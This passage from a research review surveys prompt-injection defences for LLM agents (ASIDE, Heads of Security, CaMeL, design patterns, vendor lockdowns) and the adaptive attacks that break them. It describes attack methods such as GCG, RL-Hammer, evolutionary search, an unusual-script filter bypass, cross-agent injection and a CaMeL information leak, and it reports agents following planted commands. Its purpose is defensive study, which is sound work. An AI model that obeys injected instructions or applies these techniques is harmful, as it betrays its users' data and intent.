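where s(l, k) is a vector that the network learns for that layer and level. For Llama 3.1 8B with three levels, this adds about 400,000 parameters, or 0.005%. Kariyappa and Suh, both at NVIDIA, trained models on injections with SecAlign's method and then ran a version of GCG. These are the success rates:

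| Model | Delimiters | Segment embeddings | Label at every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 29.1% | 46.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.0% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.0% | 4.0% | 2.8% |

Repeating the label helped every model, but segment embeddings made the smallest one easier to attack than delimiters did. GCG is an adaptive attack, so this is better evidence than a static benchmark. But the search stopped after 200 steps, and a longer one might have succeeded more often. The attack was also tested only on making the model print "hacked!". *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning* (2025) extends segment embeddings differently, by adding a second set of learned vectors for each role.

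### Why a label is not enforcement

Rotating a token's embedding marks its source but doesn't limit how the token can affect the rest of the computation. The attention layers still add the user's request and the stranger's email into a single sum, and ASIDE changes only the vectors that go into it. To summarise the email, the network has to recover the meaning of the rotated words, including any command among them. Only training can make it treat that command as content to report rather than an instruction to follow.

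An experiment in *ASIDE* shows that a model can carry information about which tokens are data and still often obey instructions in them. In the rotated version of Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier identified data tokens perfectly from the start and remained more accurate in later layers than with any other design. Yet 41.3% of the StruQ attacks worked on this model.

The label had some effect. Zverev and colleagues took 1,000 examples with a probe in the data and gave the probe's tokens ordinary instruction embeddings, leaving everything else the same. The model then obeyed the probe nearly twice as often. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, a review from June 2026, describes the remaining difficulty as making labels "semantically effective rather than merely decorative".

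Pant and colleagues view ASIDE more favorably, citing it as an early example of the separation their theorem calls for. But they also require a source tag that survives every layer and that attention cannot alter. ASIDE applies its rotation only once, at the input, so later layers could undo it. Reapplying the tag at every layer comes closer to meeting this requirement, but still doesn't make the network act on the tag.

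### Reducing attention to untrusted text

Two designs from autumn 2026 modify the attention mechanism. *Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) combines source embeddings with a penalty. When a token from the user or the assistant attends to untrusted text, the network subtracts a learned amount from the attention score, which reduces that text's influence. For models of up to 8 billion parameters, the paper reports attack success rates near zero on four datasets and resistance to attacks optimised against the model's weights.

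Their training data makes the task easier than it would be in practice. Only the injected command is labelled untrusted, while the document around it counts as permitted content. An email program cannot identify which sentence of a message is the attack, so it would have to label the whole message untrusted, as Zhang and colleagues suggest for outside content. The penalty would then also apply to the text the user wants summarised.

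*Heads of Security* (HoS; Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaces a uniform penalty with a separate learned gate for each attention head. The gate is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the head's attention to untrusted tokens. Some heads appear to specialise in following instructions, while others copy or compare text. Suppose a head gives equal weight to the user's request and to an injected command. With gates of 1 for the request and 0.1 for the command, their shares of the head's attention become 1/1.1 and 0.1/1.1, or 91% and 9%. Other heads can keep their gates open and read the email normally.

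Training leaves the original weights frozen and sets only the gates, which amount to 18,432 numbers for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and 46,080 for Llama 3.3 70B, which is much larger than any model in the earlier tests. Shilov and colleagues compared HoS with a later version of SecAlign, trained on the same kind of data, under two adaptive attacks. RL-Hammer trains one language model to write injections against another, using only the target's responses. Claudini uses the target's weights to search for a 120-token string, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol redesigned the attack in 50 rounds to defeat HoS.

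| Attack and target | Undefended | SecAlign | HoS |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer, GPT-OSS-20B | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| RL-Hammer, Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 82% | 1% |
| Claudini, GPT-OSS-20B | 95% | 100% | 90% |
| Claudini, Llama 3.3 70B (20 cases) | 60% | 30% | 35% |

The RL-Hammer figures are impressive, but they may understate the risk. An attacker trained directly against HoS on GPT-OSS-20B succeeded only 3.2% of the time in training, so it had few successes to learn from. The 10% figure comes from an attacker trained against SecAlign. An attacker with a better starting point might succeed more often.

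HoS mostly slowed Claudini rather than stopping it. Shilov and colleagues found that breaking half the cases on GPT-OSS-20B took about three times as much computation with HoS as without it. The attack could use at most 10^17 operations per case, which a single Nvidia H100 chip could in theory perform in under two minutes. Claudini needs the model's weights, so it threatens open models much more directly than those a company keeps on its own servers.

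The gates also lowered Llama 3.3 70B's completion rate on AgentDyn, a set of simulated shopping, coding and household tasks, from 33.7% to 18.3%. They made GPT-OSS-20B less likely to warn the user about injected commands. When Shilov and colleagues asked it to summarise emails and flag any such commands, it flagged 11% without HoS and 3% with it. A minority of heads had learned to increase their attention to untrusted text, and with only the gates on those heads switched on, the model flagged 28%.

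### ASIDE on a larger model

Shilov and colleagues also tested ASIDE on GPT-OSS-20B, a larger reasoning model, and found that the separation carried over. Three of ASIDE's developers worked on the study, which makes a careless test less likely, although the team was also promoting a rival method. They tried eight ways of training the model and chose the one with the best balance of security and usefulness. On the separation test, the model obeyed 8.7% of the probes in the data, down from 71.3%, and 89.6% of those in the instruction, down from 93.0%.

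ASIDE was much worse at using tools than the unmodified model. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, it completed 9 of 95 tasks with no attack present, while the unmodified model completed about 60. In one case, the user asked it to carry out a to-do list from a website, and ASIDE said it was fetching the list but made no tool call. No injection succeeded on AgentDojo, but an injection can't succeed if the model fails to make the tool calls the attack requires.

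A control run suggests that the lack of tool calls in the Alpaca training data did not cause the drop in score. GPT-OSS-20B kept its score after a lighter form of the same training with the rotation off (64% of tasks), but lost it with the rotation on (8%). In 79 of the 95 tasks, the chosen ASIDE model never received a tool result, so it failed before there was any outside data to rotate. The damage must have been in the weights, which had changed during training to accommodate rotated vectors.

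Shilov and colleagues' main results for RL-Hammer and Claudini cover only SecAlign, HoS and the undefended models. They don't show how well rotation resists an attacker who adapts to it.

Researchers at NVIDIA and Zoom have worked on several of these designs, including the segment embeddings that Wu and colleagues developed at Zoom, but that is still some way from putting one into a widely used model. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models rely on role tags and a trained instruction hierarchy. Shilov and colleagues had to add the gates themselves, which they could do because the weights are public. *ResumeShield* (2026), a study of AI systems that screen job applications, points out that separation by fine-tuning requires the ability to train the model. A business that rents a closed model has to wait for its supplier to build the separation in.

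### The problem of unlabelled text

Users on the forum Hacker News disagreed about whether a lab could train a model from the beginning on text that marks instructions and data. One user, SlinkyOnStairs, argued that the cost rules this out. Models take flat text because developers can collect it from the internet, and any other format would mean curating the training data by hand, at a "trillion dollar cost". Text written by other models might be cheaper, but training on it can make a model worse. Another user, gbalduzzi, objected more mildly that a model that separates context from instructions should need training data that does the same, and that no such data exists. A third, airstrike, replied that flat text is a compromise suited to current hardware, not a law of intelligence, and that someone may find a way to build source or privilege into the model.

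The trillion-dollar figure does not apply to methods that add the separation after pretraining. ASIDE's fine-tuning took at most three hours per model on eight GPUs. Training GPT-OSS-20B with HoS took 256 steps, each with 64 pairs of answers. Labeling the training data also took little work, since Alpaca already had labels, and Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o to divide 10,000 ordinary prompts into system instructions, user instructions and data. Once a model is in use, the software that fetches an email can label it by its source, so nobody has to do it by hand.

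The milder objection, which is harder to dismiss, is that a model trained on trillions of unlabelled words may have already learned whose instructions to follow before anyone introduces a label. One of the researchers behind the work on role confusion, which found that models judge a text's source partly by its style, raised this in LessWrong comments under the name charlescye. He suspected that models inherit much of their behaviour towards roles from pretraining, which would make it difficult to override later, and he expected the hard part of role embeddings to be getting models to use them. ASIDE's results fit this suspicion. The label was perfectly readable in Llama 3.1 8B but often made no difference, and teaching GPT-OSS-20B to use it ruined other skills.

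HoS shows that the loss of skills is avoidable. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge, with five worked examples in the prompt, GPT-OSS-20B scored 68.3% unmodified, 67.2% with HoS and 52.1% with ASIDE. HoS freezes the weights and trains only the gates, which preserved nearly everything the model had learned from flat text. Late separation can therefore take little training and leave general knowledge intact. However, an attacker with access to the weights still succeeded in 90% of cases in one test.

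All these experiments started from models pretrained on unlabelled text, so they cannot show whether using labels from the start of pretraining would produce a stronger separation. It is also unclear what the labels should be. An exam question on a web page is an instruction to a student but data to a program that collects web pages. A lab would have to decide whose point of view the label should take before having such a page labelled.

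## 2025 to 2026: Separating instructions from data in the software around the model

Developers who cannot retrain a model can still control which text reaches it and what its output can do. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes doing this with a controller, ordinary code that passes material between a privileged model and a quarantined one.

When the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the controller fetches the email and stores it as $VAR1. The privileged model generates an instruction to summarize $VAR1. The controller passes the text to the quarantined model and stores the result as $VAR2, then displays it when the privileged model generates an instruction to do so. The privileged model, which can call tools, receives only the variable names, so a command in the email can't reach it. The quarantined model's output may go directly to the privileged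 model only when code can check it, for example when it has to be one of a fixed set of categories.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use. Its protection fails if a single programming mistake lets untrusted text reach the privileged model, or if an attacker tricks the user into pasting malicious text into the request.

### CaMeL on one task

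Another weakness of the two-model pattern is that an injection can change a detail of an action the user wanted without adding a new action. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested in the last meeting, and both the document's name and Bob's address are in the meeting notes. The privileged model never reads the notes, but the quarantined model has to extract the address from them. If the notes contain an injection, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address, and the assistant will send the document there.

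Researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich pointed out this flaw in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) and presented a system called CaMeL to fix it. In CaMeL, the privileged model writes a complete program from the user's request, before anything reads the notes. A simplified version for this task would be:

```
notes    = find_meeting_notes()
doc_name = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
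address  = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_document(doc_name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

An interpreter made of ordinary code runs the program. It attaches tags, called capabilities, to each value to record where the value came from and who may read it. The notes are untrusted, so the document name and address derived from them are untrusted too. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives the example of a policy that allows an email only to a trusted recipient. The email goes out if the address is already known and trusted; otherwise, the system can ask the user to approve it.

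The injection could also change the document's name, so that Bob receives a confidential file instead of the one he asked for. Checking the recipient would not prevent this. The policy would also have to check whether Bob is allowed to read the file, which is why the tags record who may read the data as well as where it came from.

Willison called CaMeL the first credible defence he had seen that did not simply add more AI. Schneier (2025), in *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security*, said it looked like an important advance.

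### What CaMeL guarantees

CaMeL's main guarantee is control-flow integrity. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines this as confining an agent's tool calls to a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Untrusted data may determine which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a branch. This holds even if an attacker fully controls the quarantined model. Of the defences described so far, CaMeL comes closest to a parameterised query, because it fixes the structure of the command before the data arrives.

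The guarantee covers which actions can happen. Protecting the data passed to those actions requires policies, which someone has to write and maintain. CaMeL's developers acknowledged this burden and said that prompt injection was not fully solved. They also warned of user fatigue, in which people constantly asked for approval start agreeing to everything.

CaMeL, as described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, also assumes that the user's request is trustworthy. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies this as a gap, along with manipulated output and side channels (indirect ways for information to leak). CaMeL also depends on its interpreter's tracking being correct. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows that tags that follow only the data are not enough for every program, because a program can branch on an untrusted value and so reveal or act on it. CaMeL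 has a strict mode meant to close this gap by extending the tags to the conditions a value depends on.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found a hole in this kind of tracking. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a bank balance exceeds some threshold. CaMeL blocks a program that sends an email only if it does, because sending the email depends on a secret. But a program can hide the dependence:

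1. It sets two variables, *tmp* and *rich*, to true.
2. If the balance exceeds the threshold, it sets *tmp* to false.
3. If *tmp* is still true, it sets *rich* to false.
4. If *rich* is true, it sends the email.

For a customer with a large balance, the program skips the assignment in step 3. CaMeL tags a variable only when an assignment runs, so *rich* still counts as public and the email goes out, even though the value of *rich* reveals the secret. Garby and colleagues also found that CaMeL's interpreter runs inside an ordinary retry loop that nothing tracks. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal all of it.

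An injected email cannot insert these four steps, because the program comes from the user's request. An attacker would have to corrupt the request or find a task whose normal program already has this form. The leaks are a much smaller danger than an ordinary injection, but they show that a software guarantee holds only if the code enforcing it is correct. Garby and colleagues built an agent on an interpreter whose security they proved in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Two attacks succeeded in 1,296 attacked runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks.

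### Tasks lost and tokens spent

CaMeL's results on AgentDojo vary with the model, the policies and who ran the test. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) compare CaMeL's published results for GPT-4o with their own runs of an undefended GPT-4o agent.

| GPT-4o on AgentDojo | Undefended | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, no attack | 83.0% | 53.6% |
| Tasks completed, under attack | 50.0% | 54.5% |
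| Attacks that succeeded | 57.7% | 0.0% |

CaMeL completed over a third fewer tasks than the undefended agent when there were no attacks, but slightly more under attack, because injections often diverted the undefended agent from its task.

Other tests found larger losses. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 tasks when there was no attack. Garby and colleagues found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of banking tasks it completed. A benchmark score for CaMeL without policies therefore overstates how many tasks it can complete with full protection.

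Many tasks fail because CaMeL's privileged model has to write code for data it can't see. An ordinary agent calls a tool, looks at the result and decides what to do next, but the privileged model needs the output format in advance, such as whether the calendar tool returns a list, a table or a sentence. CaMeL's developers had added a description of the output format to every tool, and Peters-Gill and colleagues had to do the same before CaMeL performed reasonably.

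CaMeL reduces task completion less for models that plan better. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran it without policies on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks that an orchestrating agent distributes among four specialised agents. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues report that the median AgentDojo task used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as it did with an undefended agent. The token counts in their table give lower ratios, about 1.8 and 2.2. The table's averages are much higher, at 3.6 times the input and 6.1 times the output, because some tasks used far more tokens than the median. Willison noted that a smaller, cheaper model might do the quarantined reading, which would offset part of the cost.

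A zero attack success rate on AgentDojo does not prove much by itself. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also got 0.0% by having a second model clean each tool result before the agent read it, and the agent still completed 74% of tasks when there was no attack. But they broke this filter by rewriting the benchmark's standard attack in an unusual script. The filter detected the danger, yet it translated the text into English and passed it on to the agent. CaMeL does not depend on a model detecting the attack, so disguising one this way cannot add an action to its plan.

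### Several agents working together

CaMeL's guarantee applies to one agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that it can fail when several protected agents work together. In their example, the user asked an orchestrating agent to send a summary of job applicants to a coworker on Slack. The orchestrator got the data from a database agent and passed a summary to a notification agent. All three ran CaMeL with GPT-5.2.

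Someone had planted a command in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address. The command did not change the first two agents' programs, but the orchestrator included the summary in its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as its user's request. The notification agent's privileged model read the command and added the email to its program.

To prevent this, Peters-Gill and colleagues gave messages between agents one field for instructions and another for data. The receiving agent's privileged model reads only the instruction field, and the interpreter rejects any message whose instruction field depends on a tool's output. This is very similar to the pair of fields that Willison had asked AI companies for in 2022, except that ordinary code enforces it. They compared the versions on AgentDojo tasks divided among several agents, with 949 attacked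 cases for each model and version. These are the attack success rates:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL with separate fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Every attack that got past the individually protected agents had crossed from one agent to another in this way. The bottom two rows matter more for the forecast that separation will become unnecessary, because the newest models resisted nearly all of these attacks without CaMeL. On this benchmark, CaMeL gave them little or no extra security, and they completed fewer tasks with it. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's zero does not show immunity, because the benchmark does not include stronger adaptive attacks.

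### Design patterns for narrower agents

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, recommend building agents that can do only certain jobs, rather than trying for now to build a secure general-purpose agent. Their guiding rule is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger a harmful action. They describe six patterns that follow this rule to different degrees.

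| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Very little through outside data, since the model reads none |
| Plan then execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before reading any data | Change the content of those calls, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Change the answer for the attacker's own document |
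| Dual LLM | The privileged model handles untrusted text only by variable name | Corrupt the values stored in those variables |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Change the values the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the steps before the deletion, such as a database search |

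Beurer-Kellner and colleagues applied the patterns to ten kinds of agent, some of which lose very little usefulness. An email and calendar assistant rarely needs a stranger's message to tell it which actions to take, so it can usually plan its actions before reading any messages. An assistant that screens job applications can have a separate model score each résumé, so a dishonest applicant may still inflate their own score but cannot sabotage the other candidates.

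Coding agents lose much more. They read documentation and other people's code, install packages and publish changes. In the safest design Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose, a quarantined model converts outside documentation into a strictly formatted list of functions, with method names limited to, say, 30 characters. This would probably remove any injection, along with the explanations and examples that programmers read documentation for.

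### Attempts to recover the lost usefulness

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applies CaMeL's method to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. Such agents seem especially unsuited to the method because they normally decide each click after seeing the result of the last. In the paper, a planner writes the whole program in advance, including branches for situations that might arise, such as a cookie banner or a browser that is already open. At each branch, a quarantined vision model describes the screen, another quarantined call compares that description with the planner's prediction, and the interpreter chooses the branch. An average plan had 213 lines of code and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo.

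Without isolation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 109 automatically scored tasks on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer work. With isolation, it solved 62 of the same tasks (57%) when it had five attempts at each, but only 31 (28%) on the first attempt. The first-attempt rate is a better guide to present use, because five attempts help only if a person or program can tell which one worked, and a failed attempt on a real computer may already have done damage. Isolation multiplied token use by 1.88. A version based on Fides, a similar system whose planner produces one action at a time, multiplied it by 29.6.

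*SecureClaw* keeps the usual loop, in which the model reads each result before choosing its next action. It completed 59 of 97 AgentDojo tasks with no attack, about twice as many as the adapted CaMeL. Under attack, it completed 356 of 629, compared with CaMeL's 195. Its attack success rate was low, but CaMeL's was the lowest in the comparison.

*Twin Agent* (2026) divides the work between an agent that can explore untrusted material but not take privileged actions, and one that can take those actions but not see the material. The first agent sends the second compressed information as the task proceeds, so the plan can change. Compression limits what an attacker can pass to the second agent, but the compressed information can still carry a harmful message.

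Copying only part of CaMeL may not improve security. *INFUSE* (2026) tested command-line agents with a gate adapted from CaMeL, which checked each command against a policy derived from the user's request alone. The gate had hardly any effect on attack success. Progent, another system that restricts tool calls, reduced the usefulness score by 64% to 75% on three of the four models for which this was measured. Of the defences added in this experiment, only a later version of SecAlign, which trains the model itself, measurably improved security. *INFUSE* limits this conclusion to its own adaptations, which left out CaMeL's interpreter and quarantined model. Policies are also hard to write for a command line, because a single permitted command can have many different effects.

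### Instructions that the user wants followed

Separation relies on the user's request being enough to plan the task. It often is, even when the data contains an instruction. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and the bill contains an instruction to transfer money to a given account. CaMeL can plan this task without reading the bill, because paying any bill involves finding the amount and the account number, then making a transfer.

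A software project's setup guide might tell the reader to install four packages, change a configuration file and run a particular script. If a user asks an agent to set up the project, the privileged model cannot write the program, because it is not allowed to read the document that contains the steps. Foerster and colleagues describe this as a fundamental limitation of both CaMeL and Fides. They also found that many tasks that seem to depend on the data do not, because a good planner can anticipate most of what it will encounter. A planner can prepare for cookie banners this way, but it cannot anticipate the contents of an unfamiliar guide.

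The system could let the privileged model read the guide, but then a malicious line in it would have the same authority as the rest. As a partial remedy, Garby and colleagues' language lets a program promote untrusted text to trusted with an explicit command, which a reviewer can find and check. Separate rules on secrets still apply, so a promoted setup guide could direct the agent's work without gaining permission to send the user's passwords elsewhere. It could still make the agent install a harmful package. Preventing that requires judging whether each step is reasonable, and in practice the model will often have to do this. A more robust model would therefore be valuable even in a system with separate channels.

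### False data

An attacker can also mislead an agent without giving it any command. The forged approval for a travel refund, described earlier, works in this way. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls this judgement manipulation and distinguishes it from attacks in which the agent mistakes data for an instruction. If *q* is the user's request and *d* the untrusted data, the agent reaches a decision J(q, d), such as a ranking of products or a score for a research paper. The decision should depend only on the parts of *d* that are relevant to the task. If *d′* is the same data with an irrelevant manipulation added, then

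J(q, d′) = J(q, d)

Ordinary code can't enforce this because it can't determine which parts of a product review are relevant. The condition also doesn't cover lies, since a false claim that a toaster lasts twenty years is still relevant to a ranking of toasters.

False data can also misdirect an agent whose plan nobody has tampered with. Foerster and colleagues disguised an advertisement as a cookie banner. The approved plan included a step for dealing with such banners, so when the vision model mistook the advertisement for one, the agent clicked through to the attacker's site without departing from the plan. A policy could not easily prevent this, because the coordinates of a click don't show what is being clicked. Foerster and colleagues tried checking the vision model's answer against the page's underlying code and asking a second model to confirm it, but attacks got past both checks.

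This limits the damage an attacker can do, because the attacker can only use actions already in the plan. An attacker can do very little with a plan to look up a train time and much more with one that includes a bank transfer, although Foerster and colleagues expect such attacks to require several coordinated deceptions.

### What vendors have deployed

The best-known measures from the large AI companies restrict what an agent can do after an injection succeeds. They build on an idea Willison named the lethal trifecta in June 2025. An attacker can steal data through an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft.

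Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a rule for developers. Within a session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate externally.

The last property is broader than Willison's version, so the rule also covers attacks that delete files or make purchases. An email assistant could comply by reading only messages from trusted senders, by having no access to the real inbox, or by sending mail only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. An agent that needs all three properties should be supervised through human approval or some other reliable check. An agent can also change which properties it has during a session. For example, it might research a problem on the internet, then lose its ability to communicate before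 it opens internal systems.

The examples in Meta's post are hypothetical, so they show what the company recommends rather than how its own products work. Meta concedes that the rule does not fit some desirable uses, such as unsupervised background tasks, and that a user may approve a harmful action without reading it.

One of the examples is a travel assistant that may open only web addresses returned by trusted sources, not ones it constructs itself. The rule is meant to stop leaks: if an agent adds a password to the end of an address and opens it, the site's owner receives the password. Anthropic also restricts which addresses Claude may fetch. The protection depends on where permitted addresses can come from. If the agent may follow any link on a page, an attacker who controls the page can still learn something from which links it opens.

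OpenAI's Lockdown Mode goes further by disabling features. It was limited to ChatGPT Enterprise and similar plans when OpenAI introduced it in February 2026, according to Privacy Guides' *ChatGPT Adds Lockdown Mode for Protection Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). In June, OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts, including free ones, which Willison (2026) welcomed. The mode turns off live browsing, agent mode, deep research, image retrieval and file downloads, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*. ChatGPT can still read web pages, but only copies OpenAI has already stored, so browsing sends no live request outside the company's network.

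This limit is deterministic, but it does not separate instructions from data. OpenAI says that an injection in a stored page or an uploaded file can still affect ChatGPT's behaviour or the accuracy of an answer. The restrictions on web addresses do not separate instructions from data either. The Rule of Two can keep untrusted text away from an agent altogether, but it does not give the agent a way to read that text only as data.

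These measures suggest that the companies did not trust their models to resist every attack. In October 2025, Meta called prompt injection "a fundamental, unsolved weakness in all LLMs", although it presented the Rule of Two as necessary only until models can reliably detect and refuse injections. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes the mode as unnecessary for most users and meant for people and organisations that need protection against advanced threats. By default, ChatGPT keeps the features that Lockdown Mode removes, and most users rely on the model and OpenAI's other safeguards. OpenAI appears to consider these protections good enough for people whom few attackers will single out, but not for those who expect a determined attacker.

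## October to December 2025: Adaptive attacks and official doubts about a full solution

A few months before OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations tested 12 published defences against a determined attacker. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*). The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates close to zero.

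The 12 defences work in four ways:

- Three change the prompt. Spotlighting marks the untrusted text, prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after it, and RPO adds wording that a computer search has optimised against jailbreaks.
- Three train the model. These are StruQ, Meta SecAlign (the later version of SecAlign) and Circuit Breakers, which targets jailbreaks.
- Four are detectors that scan text and block whatever they flag: Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
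- Two depend on a secret. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the untrusted text, and treats a failure as a sign of injection. MELON runs the agent again with a summarising task in place of the user's request. If the agent makes the same tool calls, the untrusted text probably caused them.

In every attack, the attacker proposed texts, scored how close each came to working, kept the best candidates and revised them, then repeated the process. Nasr and colleagues automated this loop in several ways. Gradient search, the method behind GCG, was unreliable, and they used it only against RPO. With reinforcement learning, they trained a language model to write better attacks by rewarding it for progress. In evolutionary search, one language model rewrote the most promising earlier texts and another graded the results, with a limit of 800 queries to the target.

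The table shows the results of the evolutionary search on 80 AgentDojo cases. The static columns show how often one of the benchmark's standard attacks worked.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
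| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The search rarely needed all the queries it was allowed. Successful attacks on Gemini took a median of 13 to 46 queries, depending on the defence.

Training did not protect models any better. StruQ's developers had found that no handwritten attack worked more than 2% of the time, but the attacker trained by reinforcement learning succeeded in every case. The attack success rate against Meta SecAlign rose from 2% with AgentDojo's static attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search got past MELON 76% of the time without information about how the defence worked and 95% of the time with it. The attacks on the two jailbreak defences succeeded at least 96% of the time.

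GPT-5 Mini with no added defence was harder to attack than Gemini 2.5 Pro was under six of the seven defences, so the choice of model mattered more than almost any added defence. Spotlighting lowered the attack success rate against GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, which is hard to reconcile with the conclusion of Nasr and colleagues that prompting defences add no robustness. Results varied a lot between runs of the search, so some of that difference may be due to chance. Nasr and colleagues expected that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too.

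### The human competition

Nasr and colleagues also ran an online competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Competitors wrote injections for 40 challenges and revised them after seeing the agent's reasoning and tool calls. The organisers did not tell competitors which models they were attacking or whether a defence was in place. Even so, each challenge was beaten by at least one competitor.

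In 29 scenarios that both people and the evolutionary search attempted, the human competitors collectively succeeded in all of them and the search succeeded in 69%. Three competitors tried every scenario. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two.

A group of attackers can reach a collective score of 100% even when very few of their attempts succeed. In one office task, only 0.2% to 0.3% of submissions against GPT-5 Mini worked, with or without prompt sandwiching. At 0.2%, one success takes 500 submissions on average, which is a lot of work for one person but manageable for a large group that divides it.

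### Why static benchmarks misled

Static benchmarks consist largely of attacks that fooled earlier models. Developers often train defences on similar examples, so a good score may mean only that the defence handles familiar attacks. On GPT-5 Mini, the standard attack failed against every defence, but it also failed when there was no defence, so the test could not show whether any defence helped. It also missed weaknesses that the search found in 47% to 81% of cases.

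Some developers had also tested their defences with automated attacks, but they usually took a general method from earlier work, gave it little computing power and did not adapt it to the defence. Researchers on image recognition had made the same mistake for years, and simple variants of known attacks regularly broke their published defences. Training image-recognition models on a fixed set of attacks did not help for long. Developers got meaningful protection only when they kept generating new attacks against the current version of the model during training.

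Unlike a stranger sending an email, the attackers could see how the agent responded, and the evolutionary search also received the detectors' confidence scores. A real attacker could get some of this feedback by practising on a personal account with the same product. Nasr and colleagues put no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take.

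The paper left out CaMeL and similar systems. In most of its scenarios, an attack on such a system was bound to fail because the system plans its tool calls before reading the untrusted text. The paper added that these systems suit a limited range of tasks and are noticeably less useful. Its results are therefore strong evidence against the prompts, training methods and detectors used as defenses in 2025, but not against system-level separation.

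### Tokens without privileges

The same month, Schneier and Barath Raghavan (2025) argued in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* that the trouble lies in the design of language models. OODA stands for observe, orient, decide and act, a cycle that US Air Force colonel John Boyd described for fighter pilots. An AI agent repeats the same cycle, but an adversary can write much of what it observes.

A language model processes a sequence of tokens, and Schneier and Raghavan wrote that "no mechanism exists to mark token privileges". They rejected three proposed fixes because attackers can type delimiters themselves, claim a high place in an instruction hierarchy, and target a second model as well as the first. An injection may also survive in a summary of the conversation, and deleting the agent's memory to remove it also deletes context the agent needs. Schneier and Raghavan concluded that an agent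 can be any two of fast, smart and secure, but not all three.

Taken literally, the claim about marking was already out of date. Role tags mark privileges, ordinary code can stop attackers from forging them, and *ASIDE* had marked every data token seven months earlier. A narrower version of the claim holds, because nothing yet forced models to act on the marks. The objection to a second model does not apply to CaMeL, whose quarantined model has no tools. Schneier himself had praised CaMeL earlier in the year.

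Schneier and Raghavan also wrote that "we can’t build reliable systems on unreliable foundations". A reader of Schneier's blog, A Nonny Bunny, replied that shops and hospitals are fairly reliable even though they depend on people. The reply is fair, because organisations limit what any one employee can do and check important decisions. Those limits and checks are a form of system-level separation, so the reply does not support relying on the model alone.

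### The "inherently confusable deputy"

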